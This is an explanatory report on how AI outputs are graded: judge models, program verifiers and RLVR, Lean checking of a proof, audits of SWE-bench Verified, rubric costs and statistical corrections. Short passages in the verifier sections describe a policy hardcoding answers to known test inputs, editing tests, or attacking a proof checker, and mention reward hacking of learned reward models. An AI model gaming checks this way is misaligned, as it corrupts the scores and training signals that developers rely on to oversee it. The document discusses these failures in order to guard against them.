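The evidence best supports using AI labels for short summaries and everyday dialogue, where people liked the resulting policies as much as those trained on human labels. AI labels are also well suited to judging harmlessness, provided that people check whether the policy has started refusing reasonable requests. In both cases, developers should control for length and reverse the order of each pair.

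Judge models can also check claims against a document, but only if they receive the document. For long professional work, the EuroExec results support using a judge to rank models that differ clearly in quality, but not to set a pass mark or replace an expert's decision about a particular answer. The study tested only one judge.

People should still handle disputed corrections from users, because a judge may reject information that would improve the policy. Lee and colleagues also recommend trained human experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment, where a biased label could do serious harm. Even in these fields, developers could test an approach suggested by some studies that Lambert cites, in which a model labels most examples and people label the difficult ones. Developers would then need a reliable way to recognise difficult examples, and the judge's own confidence may not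 provide it.

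## Programs that check answers

Judge models make systematic errors that extra samples don't remove. For some tasks, developers can avoid these errors by taking the reward from a verifier, a program that checks answers, as in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Lambert describes RLVR as the newest of three kinds of late-stage training. Training on example answers mainly teaches format, training on preference labels mainly teaches style, and RLVR improves performance on tasks that a program can check.

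### From an answer to a reward

Suppose the task is to find the remainder when 2¹⁰ is divided by 7. Before training, somebody stores the correct answer, 2, in an answer key. The policy then writes several solutions and puts each final answer in a marked place, such as a box. The verifier extracts this answer without checking the working, converts it to a standard form so that "2" and "2.0" count as equal, and compares it with the key. A match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.

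Suppose the policy writes four solutions. The first works out that 2¹⁰ is 1,024 and divides by 7, which leaves 2. The second uses a shortcut: 2³ leaves a remainder of 1, so 2⁹ does too, and 2¹⁰ leaves 2. The third miscalculates 2¹⁰ as 1,042 and answers 6. The fourth guesses 2. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 1, so group relative policy optimization gives each of the three matching solutions an advantage of about +0.58 and the miscalculation about −1.73. Training makes both sound methods more likely, but it does the same for guessing. Guesses match the answer key less often than sound working does, so over many problems training should favor the sound methods.

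For code, the verifier runs the program. Suppose the policy has to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers, meaning the middle value in order of size, or the average of the two middle values if the list has an even length. Three unit tests might give these results:

| Input | Expected result | Function that forgets to sort | Function that takes the upper middle value | Correct function |
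|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4, 1, 3, 2 | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Reward | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model might write three functions for a task with three tests, where one function passes every test and the two faulty ones pass one and two. If the developer requires a function to pass every test, only the correct one earns a reward. The developer could instead give a third of a point for each test passed, so the faulty functions would earn 0.33 and 0.67. This gives a weak model something to learn from before it can solve the whole task, but it also rewards functions that don't work.

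In its January 2025 paper on DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a model can learn from such simple rewards. For an experimental version, R1-Zero, it skipped the usual training on example answers and rewarded only correct results and the required layout. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and the model learnt to write longer solutions and recheck its own steps. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models in this experiment because it had found them prone to reward hacking in long training runs.

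### Why checking can be cheaper than solving

Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Many problems in mathematics and programming are similar, in that checking an answer takes much less work than finding it.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* describes MirrorCode, a benchmark in which a model has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The verifier runs tests, some of them hidden from the model, and compares the new program's output with the original's. One attempt took 19 days, but nobody had to read the resulting code to check it.

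Other tasks have no easy check. No rule separates a good advertisement from a dull one. The clear test of a business plan is whether it works, but finding out may take years. A claim that a program has no security holes covers every possible attack, so checking it by trial could take as much searching as an attacker would need. The solver can sometimes make such a claim easier to check by supplying a proof.

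### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros of a function connected with the distribution of prime numbers lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood set. Because it covers infinitely many zeros, computing more of them could never prove it. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's model Claude.

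The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that this is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. At ten seconds a line, one person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 24 years to read it.

In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks each step of a proof. It accepts a step only if the step follows by fixed rules from axioms or from results it has already accepted. Lean has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages. A bug in one version is unlikely to occur in another, so running several gives much stronger evidence that a proof is correct than running one.

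The Lean community and the volunteers behind Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they used the official kernel and several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept an incorrect proof. They ran the checks on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere. A developer who trains a policy on Lean proofs needs similar protection, because the policy could otherwise learn to attack the checker.

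Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compiled all 175,187 files of the proof without an error. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了*, a Japanese account of the work, reports that two independent checkers accepted the proof, one in about 28 minutes and the other in about three. Alpöge began working on the problem in earnest on 6 October and reached a proof of a more general version on 16 November. Finding the proof took over 2,000 times as long as the slower check, not counting the time to compile the files. Another checker stopped on five files when it reached a limit on computing steps, then accepted them after Sutherland raised the limit.

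Lean's kernel guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists three things that people still have to confirm:

- **Axioms.** An author can add an extra axiom and so assume something that needed proof. Sutherland found only Lean's three standard axioms.
- **Shortcuts.** Lean's "sorry" command stands in for a missing proof, and everything built on it will still go through. Other commands rely on more software than the kernel alone.
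- **Meaning.** The formal statement has to express the conjecture that mathematicians had in mind.

It is easy to change a claim's meaning by accident when translating it into Lean. Subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. Somebody who translates an ordinary claim about subtraction without noticing this could end up with a different and much easier claim, and Lean's kernel would accept a proof of it.

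In this case, people had already written the statement. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project that added the theory of these functions to Mathlib, including a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The project's contributors couldn't have worded it to suit a proof that did not yet exist. Two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement. Mathematicians therefore had to understand only a short definition and the concepts behind it, not 17 million lines of argument. They still have to work out the ideas in the proof, and Alpöge plans to rewrite it in a more readable form.

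### How verifiers go wrong

Most verifiers are much weaker than Lean's kernel. They can make mistakes, such as rejecting correct work, even when the task is just to write a function that computes a median. If a test calls the function "get_median" but the instructions never mention that name, a correct function called "median" will fail.

Programs that check answers can also accept wrong work. Suppose a function sorts numbers as if they were words, so that 10 comes before 2. It passes all three tests in the table because they contain only single digits. For the list 10, 9, 2, however, it returns 2 instead of 9. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, attribute such false positives to tests that cover only part of the required behaviour.

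A policy can also exploit the tests. For example, a function meant to calculate medians could instead recognise the three test inputs and return stored answers. Hiding the tests makes this harder, but a policy that can edit files may change the tests. Exploiting tests in training can carry over to the policy's other behaviour. Accepting wrong answers (false positives) usually does more harm in training than rejecting correct ones (false negatives), but both make the score wrong when the tests are used to measure performance.

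### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was for some time the standard test of how well models fix software. It contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug and the unfixed code. Hidden tests check that the bug is gone and everything else still works. To build the set in 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and kept those that seemed fair.

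In February 2026 OpenAI advised developers to stop using it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or 82 of the 138:

| Fault | Problems | Share of the 138 |
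|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on one way of writing the solution | 49 | 35.5% |
| Tests require features that the description doesn't mention | 26 | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 7 | 5.1% |

One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", which the problem description never mentioned. Many valid solutions failed immediately because they had no function of that name. Another problem was based on a change that had fixed three faults in a piece of mathematical software. Its description covered only one of the faults, but the tests covered all three.

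OpenAI chose these 138 problems because a strong model kept failing them, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole set. If the other 362 problems were all sound, 16.4% of the benchmark would be faulty.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible from the description alone. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software. On a 500-problem test, 31 problems account for 6.2 percentage points. The best published score had risen by only six points in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so remembered answers could distort comparisons between leading models.

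The original selection and the audit together took nearly 6,000 expert reviews. The tests could run automatically, but developers needed people to check whether the results were meaningful.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

The audit looked for correct solutions that the tests rejected. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) looks mainly at the opposite problem, flawed solutions that the tests accepted. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 AI-written changes from the same benchmark. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

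Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved 68% of these. METR used that figure as the baseline, so a model with a 34% approval rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some AI changes were badly written, some broke other code and some did not fix the original fault.

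The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually revise a change after review. The models also dated from 2025 or earlier, so the gap may differ for current ones. Even so, passing the tests was a lower standard than being good enough to use.

METR also checked a small number of changes that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change in only one of 27 problems. This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure, because OpenAI picked problems that a strong model kept failing and counted faulty tests rather than wrongly rejected changes. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes, so faulty tests probably account for a growing share of their remaining failures.

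Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, designed its FrontierCode benchmark to predict whether a project's maintainer would accept a code change. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects, along with criteria for correctness, style, test quality and keeping to the scope of the request. A change scores zero if it fails any "blocking" criterion, one that the maintainer would refuse a change for failing. Otherwise its score is a weighted total of rubric items. Unit tests, rubrics and other verifiers apply the criteria, so the maintainers don't review each new change.

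Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark, which the company released in October. Its tasks are larger and its instructions shorter than those in many earlier benchmarks. For example, a request may mention a bug in one place when similar code nearby has the same bug. A solution that fixes only the bug mentioned would satisfy the literal request but fail the criteria for thoroughness. At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

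Cognition's accuracy claims are harder to assess. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark, but they apply the figure to false positives in one place and to all grading errors in another. The detailed criteria at least address the weakness METR found, because they cover much more of what a maintainer looks for.

### Human work done in advance

FrontierCode's maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. The first version had 150 tasks, so it took at least 6,000 hours of expert work before any model could attempt the full set. Automatic checking has moved much of the human work from grading outputs to preparing tasks and standards.

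Developers are trying to extend this approach to work that ordinary tests can't check. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese-language feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes how experts write requests, reference answers and detailed rubrics. One former journalist spent several hours on each task, which other workers then reviewed.

Some projects build a simulated workplace, which developers call an environment. Mercor puts lawyers, bankers, consultants or teachers into teams and gives them email, calendars and chat. Each team acts out a business problem, such as whether an invented mining company should move into data centres, and produces at least 100 files, including meeting notes and financial forecasts. A second team uses the files to write requests that a model will get wrong, then writes the rubrics for grading its attempts.

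An environment must also respond to what the model does. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on companies that sell training data, gives the example of a manager who says only that they want to see someone in Shanghai next week. The model has to search the manager's messages to find out who, check the calendar and book the trip. The supplier therefore needs a working mailbox, calendar and booking system, and has to reset them all before the next attempt.

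A program can check whether the model sent an email or booked a seat on the right day. It can't easily check whether the trip was well planned, so experts break that judgement into a rubric of separate criteria. Some rubrics have 40 or 50 items and others more than 100. A judge model often decides whether an output meets each item, so a rubric narrows the judge's task but doesn't remove its biases.

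### When a rubric saves time

Suppose an expert spends H hours writing a rubric, and a person would need t hours to grade one output. The rubric starts to save human time when the number of outputs it has graded exceeds

N = H ÷ t

For example, an eight-hour rubric for answers that take 50 minutes each to grade pays for itself at the tenth answer. The break-even point is much later when people can grade quickly:

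| Time to write the rubric | Break-even if a person needs 10 minutes per output | Break-even if a person needs 50 minutes per output |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 hours | 21 outputs | 4.2 outputs |
| 8 hours | 48 outputs | 9.6 outputs |
| 40 hours | 240 outputs | 48 outputs |

Training can quickly produce many outputs to grade. If a policy makes 16 attempts at a task on each of ten occasions, the rubric grades 160 outputs. People would need 133 hours to grade them at 50 minutes each, so a rubric that took eight hours to write would save about 125 hours. But at ten minutes each, people would need only 27 hours, and a rubric that took 40 hours to write would take longer than the grading it replaced.

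Benchmarks reuse rubrics in a similar way. Lu and colleagues ran each model five times at every level of reasoning effort, so a model with four levels would need 20 gradings per task. If a person needed ten minutes for each grading, automating it would save 40 hours over 12 such models, enough to make up for a task that took 40 hours to prepare.

The simple formula assumes that every rubric is usable and that nobody checks the machine's grades. If only a share u of rubrics is good enough to keep, and people spend c hours per output on spot checks, the break-even point becomes

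N = H ÷ (u × (t − c))

If a rubric takes eight hours to write and human grading takes 50 minutes per output, five minutes of checking per output and a one-third rejection rate for rubrics raise the break-even point from 9.6 outputs to 16. H may also be higher than a company's records suggest. A television writer said in the Chinese feature that he had switched off the time-tracking software while reading instructions, and worked unpaid when a task ran over its limit.

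A rubric also stops being useful for training once the model passes or fails every attempt. Developers can delay this by altering the tasks. 虎嗅网 reports that a buyer might turn 100,000 purchased items into 300,000 by changing their form. The supplier then has to produce new tasks for the next order, such as ones from a different branch of law.

### Prices and defects

People in the Chinese industry told the same publication that records of user behavior in an application sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each, or about $150 to $440. A record of a complete work process can sell for around 10,000 yuan, or nearly $1,500. These prices are only a rough guide to the cost of a full environment, which also needs working software, tasks and a verifier.

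Suppliers set their prices partly by what experts would normally earn and how long they work. They sell some data sets to a single laboratory and can sell others to several customers. If five laboratories share a rubric, each bears only a fifth of H, but they all get the same errors.

The evidence on defects in these environments is mostly anecdotal. In 2025, models often failed tasks because the underlying software broke down, and running many attempts at once could crash an environment. Such failures have reportedly become less common in 2026. Some suppliers also record only one route through a task, so a model that chooses a different but reasonable route may get no realistic response. This has much the same effect as a test that accepts only one form of solution. Some buyers have blacklisted suppliers after finding their data disorganised, but the report doesn't give a defect rate. OpenAI's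 audit provides firmer numbers, but for coding tests, not simulated offices.

Developers can automatically find some defects in coding tasks and their tests. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes how the data company built 65 tasks from its own engineers' changes. The tests for each task had to pass with the engineers' fix and fail without it. Each task then had to pass 11 further automatic checks and a review for weaknesses.

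Checking the tests against the original fix would not have caught the "get_annotation" problem, because that fix used the name its own tests expected. To find that kind of fault, a developer needs a second correct solution written by someone who hasn't seen the first, or a person who compares the tests with the instructions. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes a process with more guidance and more checking. Engineers build each environment by hand, experts add a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names that the tests will use, and people check that the tests are relevant and give consistent results.

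## How many human labels an automatic judge can save

Developers can use human spot checks to correct a judge model's results, as well as to decide whether to trust it. If people label a random sample of the outputs the judge scored, a developer can estimate the judge's average error and subtract it from the result. This is often useful when a developer wants to know how often a new model is right and has a cheap machine verdict on every answer, but can afford human labels on only a few hundred.

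Averaging machine verdicts alone doesn't remove the judge's bias, so the result can look very precise and still be wrong. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from uncorrected judge scores. In 50 runs, none contained the true value.

### Correcting the judge's average

Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many machine labels with a few human ones. It has two steps:

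1. Average the judge's scores over a large set of answers.
2. Take a small random sample that both people and the judge have scored, and add the average difference between the two.

estimate = average judge score + average of (human score − judge score)

Suppose the judge accepts 83% of 10,000 answers. People then label another 200 answers and accept 78% of them, while the judge accepts 82% of the same 200. The judge's rate is 4 percentage points higher than the human rate on this sample, so subtracting 4 points from 83% gives an estimate of 79%. The estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the judge's expected bias is the same on both sets.

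The estimate still varies from sample to sample. If there are N answers with only a machine score and n with both scores, its variance is

variance of judge scores ÷ N + variance of (human score − judge score) ÷ n

More machine labels shrink the first term towards zero. Only more human labels, or a better judge, can shrink the second.

### What each human label is worth

A developer can also rely on the judge only in part, by multiplying its scores by a weight λ in both steps. A weight of 0 ignores the judge and a weight of 1 gives the formula above. With unlimited machine labels, the variance of the estimate is

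(H − 2λC + λ²M) ÷ n

H is the variance of the human scores, M is the variance of the machine scores and C is their covariance, which measures how far the two rise and fall together. The best weight is λ = C ÷ M, and the variance is then

H × (1 − ρ²) ÷ n

Here ρ is the correlation between human and machine scores, C ÷ √(H × M). Human labels alone would give a variance of H ÷ n. With the judge's help, each human label therefore does the work of

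1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

labels, and the share of human labels saved is simply ρ².

| Correlation ρ | Work done by one human label | Human labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 49% |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 90% |

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no other unbiased method can do better when both scores are yes or no, people label a random sample, and the method can use only the scores, not the content of the questions.

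### A judge that agrees 84% of the time

Take a model that is right 80% of the time, and a judge that accepts 90% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with people on 84% of answers. It accepts exactly as many answers as are right, so its average bias is zero. But the human labels and the judge's labels each have a variance of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and their covariance is 0.72 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.08, so their correlation ρ is only 0.5. To measure the model's accuracy with a standard error of two percentage points, a developer would need 400 human labels without the judge and 300 with it.

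The judge saves a quarter of the human labels when its scores are given the best weight, 0.5. At a weight of 1 it saves none, because the variance of the difference between human and judge scores is 0.16, the same as the variance of the human scores alone.

An unbiased judge saves so little because the developer doesn't know that the bias is zero and has to estimate it from the same few human labels. Agreement also makes a judge look more useful than it is when most answers are right. If 80% of answers were right, a judge that accepted answers at random 80% of the time would agree with people 68% of the time and have zero bias, but it would save no human labels.

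The developer also doesn't need a huge number of machine labels. In this example, the factor is 1.14 with one machine label for each human label and 1.29 with ten, close to the 1.33 that unlimited machine labels would give.

### Why the saving stops at half

Developers most need help measuring their newest models, which may be better than any available judge. Dorner and colleagues proved that ρ² is then at most 0.5, so a judge can save at most half of the human labels. This limit applies when the judge agrees with the true scores at least half the time, but no more often than the model is right.

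To see where the limit comes from, suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the judge misjudges five of the answers. In a favourable case, the judge rejects all five wrong answers and five right ones. The 90 answers it accepts are then all right, but each answer it rejects is as likely to be right as wrong, so people still have to find out which of those ten are wrong.

The remaining variance is 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025, compared with 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 without the judge. One human label used with the judge therefore gives as much precision as 1.9 labels without it. If the model and the judge both improved, this figure would approach two but never reach it. A judge with a less favourable mix of five mistakes would save fewer labels. For example, a judge that accepted all 100 answers would also make only five mistakes, but it would save no labels.

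A better judge raises the limit. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the model, the prediction-powered method can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 2 ÷ ε. With half as many mistakes, the limit is four. The judge in the 84% example makes 0.8 times as many mistakes as the model, so its limit is 2.5, but the actual reduction is only a factor of 1.33.

Dorner and colleagues also measured the correlations on real tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general and academic knowledge, they used one model's answers in place of the answer key. The possible gain stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Even GPT-4 judging Llama 3 70B, a weaker model, gave a gain below two. On MT-Bench, experts had compared replies from six chatbots, and GPT-4 judged the same comparisons. The gain came close to two for some of the chatbots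 but never reached it.

A judge can give more information by reporting a probability instead of a yes or no. Using the probability that Llama 3.1 405B assigned to each answer raised the gain in every case. The gain slightly exceeded two when evaluating Llama 3 70B, but not when evaluating Claude 3.5, which was stronger than the judge.

These experiments used models that are now old, but the theorem depends on how accurate the judge is relative to the model it judges, so it also applies to newer pairs. The main exception is work that is much easier to check than to do, where the judge may be far more accurate than the model and the limit no longer applies. The same is true if developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. Dividing the questions into groups and correcting each group separately can also help, although in the team's tests of the newest models this rarely gained more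 than a factor of two over ordinary sampling from the same groups.

The theorem also covers only unbiased methods. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) accepted a little bias in exchange for less variance. They used the human labels to set a plausible range for each of the judge's error rates, then found the model accuracy that best explained all the labels within those ranges. This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% when they also grouped answers by the judge's confidence. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. A 30% reduction is like having 1.4 times as many labels, so the method helps but people still need to label some answers.

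### When a weaker judge reverses a ranking

Even a developer who only wants to know which model is better may need the correction, because an uncorrected judge can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose a judge gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and its answers serve as the answer key. Model A gets the same 80 right and five of the other 20, while Model B gets the same 80 right and 15 of the other 20. Because the key is wrong on those 20 questions, it rewards only wrong answers there. Model A therefore scores 95 and Model B scores 85, even though Model B got 10 more questions right.

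| | Questions right | Score against the judge's key |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 95 |
| Model B | 95 | 85 |

Dorner and colleagues proved that this reversal always happens on two-choice questions if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right. Real models only partly meet this condition. When the team used answers from Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, to rank the ten best models on a public leaderboard, the order changed a great deal but did not fully reverse. A reversal is a risk but not certain, since the EuroExec judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts.

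A judge with high agreement may still be unable to tell similar models apart. If a judge agrees with the truth a share r of the time, it can overstate or understate any one model's score by up to 1 − r. Without further information, it can separate only models that differ by more than 2 × (1 − r), which is 30 percentage points at 85% agreement. Leading models often differ by two or three points, so separating them would require agreement of about 99%.

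### Splitting a budget between people and machines

The saving in money also depends on the prices of the two kinds of label. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, studied a judge that scores every answer and a trusted rater who scores only some. They found that the best share for the trusted rater is

share = √((price of machine label ÷ price of trusted label) × E ÷ (H − E))

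E is the average squared difference between the two ratings, and H is again the variance of the trusted ratings. If E is close to or larger than H, the developer should use only the trusted rater.

In the 84% example, E and H are both 0.16, so the judge's raw verdicts save no human labels. The developer can improve them by converting each verdict into a probability. An accepted answer is right 90% of the time (720 out of 800) and a rejected one 40% of the time (80 out of 200). Using 0.9 and 0.4 as the judge's scores lowers E to 0.12. The table shows what it would then cost to reach a standard error of two points at the illustrative prices of $5 and $0.01, and at the 2023 list prices.

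| Price of human and machine label | Share people should label | Cost with the judge | Cost with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 and $0.01 | 8% | $1,578 | $2,000 |
| $0.67 and $0.06 | 52% | $276 | $268 |

At the 2023 prices, the judge would slightly increase the bill. At the first pair of prices, it saves 21%. Even free machine labels could save at most 25%, because the developer would still need 300 human labels. The calculation assumes that the developer already knows the 90% and 40% figures, but estimating them would take human labels.

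If some answers are harder to judge than others, the developer can send more of the hard ones to the trusted rater. The best rule is to send each answer with a probability proportional to the judge's typical error on similar answers, and to send every answer for which that error is above a threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried this on 1,073 comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of chatbot answers. They estimated GPT-4's win rate to within about five percentage points using 40% of the usual budget.

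That is a 2.5-fold saving, but the experiment used no human labels. The trusted rating was the majority of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the judge was a small Gemma model that the team had trained to predict those verdicts. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, the method still saved money, but choosing the uncertain answers was little better than choosing at random because the judge's estimates of its own uncertainty were too poor.

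Developers can also divide their budget among several judges. Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, started with 250 human labels and calculated how many scores to buy from each judge and how to weight them. On Chatbot Arena data, the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best single choice for small budgets, and adding the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro helped only with larger ones. Using Pro alone was never the best choice, because its scores correlated no better with people's votes than Flash's did. In another experiment, judges that reasoned for longer about mathematical solutions became more accurate but not generally less biased, so their scores still needed correcting.

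Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) give a simpler rule in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, which is to score each answer with the judge whose price multiplied by variance is lowest. But they assume that judges are unbiased and err independently, which is often untrue of real judges.

### When people alone are cheaper

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared the two approaches on recent models. Eight models answered up to 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and each model judged the other seven, which gave 56 pairs. The team corrected each judge using two error rates:

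accuracy = (share accepted − false positive rate) ÷ J

As with noisy rewards, J is the share of right answers that the judge accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In the 84% example, J is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and the formula gives (0.8 − 0.4) ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, which is the true accuracy.

The judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only six of the 56 pairs. The largest saving came when GPT-5.5 judged the small Llama 3.1 8B, where each human label was as useful as 1.45 labels without the judge. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5, its verdicts were 84% accurate, but the developer would have needed four times as many human labels as without it. On 1,000 questions from MMMU-Pro, which include images, no judge saved any labels. GPT-5.5, for example, accepted 40% of the wrong answers it judged.

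These results make judges look worse than they are, because the correction wastes information. It uses human labels only to estimate how often the judge is wrong, although the same labels also show how often the model is right. In the 84% example, the correction would need about 1,140 human labels, compared with 400 for human labelling alone and 300 for the weighted prediction-powered method. Landesberg and Narayan found a similar gap on 9,999 pairs of chatbot answers, where correcting by error rates gave confidence intervals nine times as wide as their own method did. But the error-rate method stayed accurate when the labelled sample had a different share of good answers from the test set, while Landesberg and Narayan's became biased.

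For the six successful pairs, Choi and colleagues also calculated how much a human label must cost before the judge saves money, and the thresholds ranged from $0.09 to $21.55. Twelve minutes of work by an expert earning $111 an hour costs more than even the highest threshold. For long professional outputs, the judge's ability to tell right from wrong would therefore usually matter more than the cost of running it.

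A developer can also save labels without a judge, by using the model's stated confidence in its answers. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by stated confidence and had simulated people check a random sample from each group, in proportion to its size. With 200 labels, the typical error was 2.46 percentage points. An ordinary random sample would need about 250 labels to do as well. The confidence figures don't have to be accurate, as long as the answers in more confident groups are right more often. Checking the same number of answers in every group raised the error to 4.56 points, because too many labels went to small groups.

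### Why 32 judges count as few

Another way to improve a cheap judge is to add more judges and average their verdicts. This works well if they make different mistakes. If the average correlation between their errors is r, then k judges are worth only

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.48, 32 judges are worth two independent votes, and an unlimited number would be worth only 2.1.

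Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models as judges on three language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each task had 1,000 items, with labels from 100 people for each item. Together, the 32 models were worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, depending on the task. An earlier analysis they cite found that nine judges were worth about two votes, so the extra models seem to add very little.

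The team also measured how closely the panel's votes matched the full spread of human opinion on each item. The votes matched it about as well as 2.3, 3.8 or 3.4 randomly chosen people would, depending on the task. If the pattern continued, an unlimited number of similar judges would match it no better than four people. On a separate set of online comments, a different panel of 32 matched the spread of opinions about toxicity only as well as 1.5 people.

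Judges that are good at finding the majority view can do poorly in this second comparison. If 60% of people choose one label and all 32 models choose it too, the panel identifies the majority label but misses the other 40% of opinions. For a question with a correct answer, the figure of about two votes is more relevant.

Changing which judges are on a panel can help more than adding judges. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members. In every case they found a panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and, by their measure, 25% to 56% more diverse. The new members ranked 15th or lower on their own, but they made different mistakes from the strong models that stayed.

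### How one method reports a 14-fold saving

Landesberg and Narayan report a much larger saving than the factor-of-two limit seems to allow. They compared five chatbot set-ups on about 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts. A cheap judge, GPT-4.1 nano, scored all 25,000 answers for $3.50. GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much per answer, supplied 250 trusted scores for $0.55. They used these to learn which GPT-5 score each GPT-4.1 nano score corresponds to, adjusting for answer length. The method cost $4.05 in total, compared with $55 for having GPT-5 score every answer, and it put 99% of the pairs of set-ups in the right order.

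The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Dorner and colleagues asked how many trusted labels are needed for equal precision. The 14-fold figure compares the cost of a good ranking with the cost of labelling every answer, which gives far more precision than the ranking needed. For $4.05, a developer could also have bought about 370 GPT-5 scores for each set-up and used no judge. A fair test would compare the judge with that option, which the 14-fold figure doesn't do.

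The ranking was also fairly easy, because one of the five set-ups was designed to give unhelpful answers and appears in four of the ten possible pairs. Across all the team's experiments, including those with fewer prompts, the corrected scores ordered an average of 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the uncorrected scores.

The trusted labels came from GPT-5, a stronger model, and not from people. GPT-4.1 nano may predict the scores of another OpenAI model better than it predicts human opinion, which would raise ρ. A developer who wants to measure human opinion would first have to show that GPT-5's scores match it.

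Finally, the team learnt the correction on one set-up and reused it for the other four. For a single set-up the saving was 8.8-fold, and it fell to 3.5-fold when a quarter of the scores were trusted ones. The factor-of-two limit applies when a judge's bias can change from model to model, so that each model needs its own human labels. Reusing a correction removes that need, but only if the bias stays the same.

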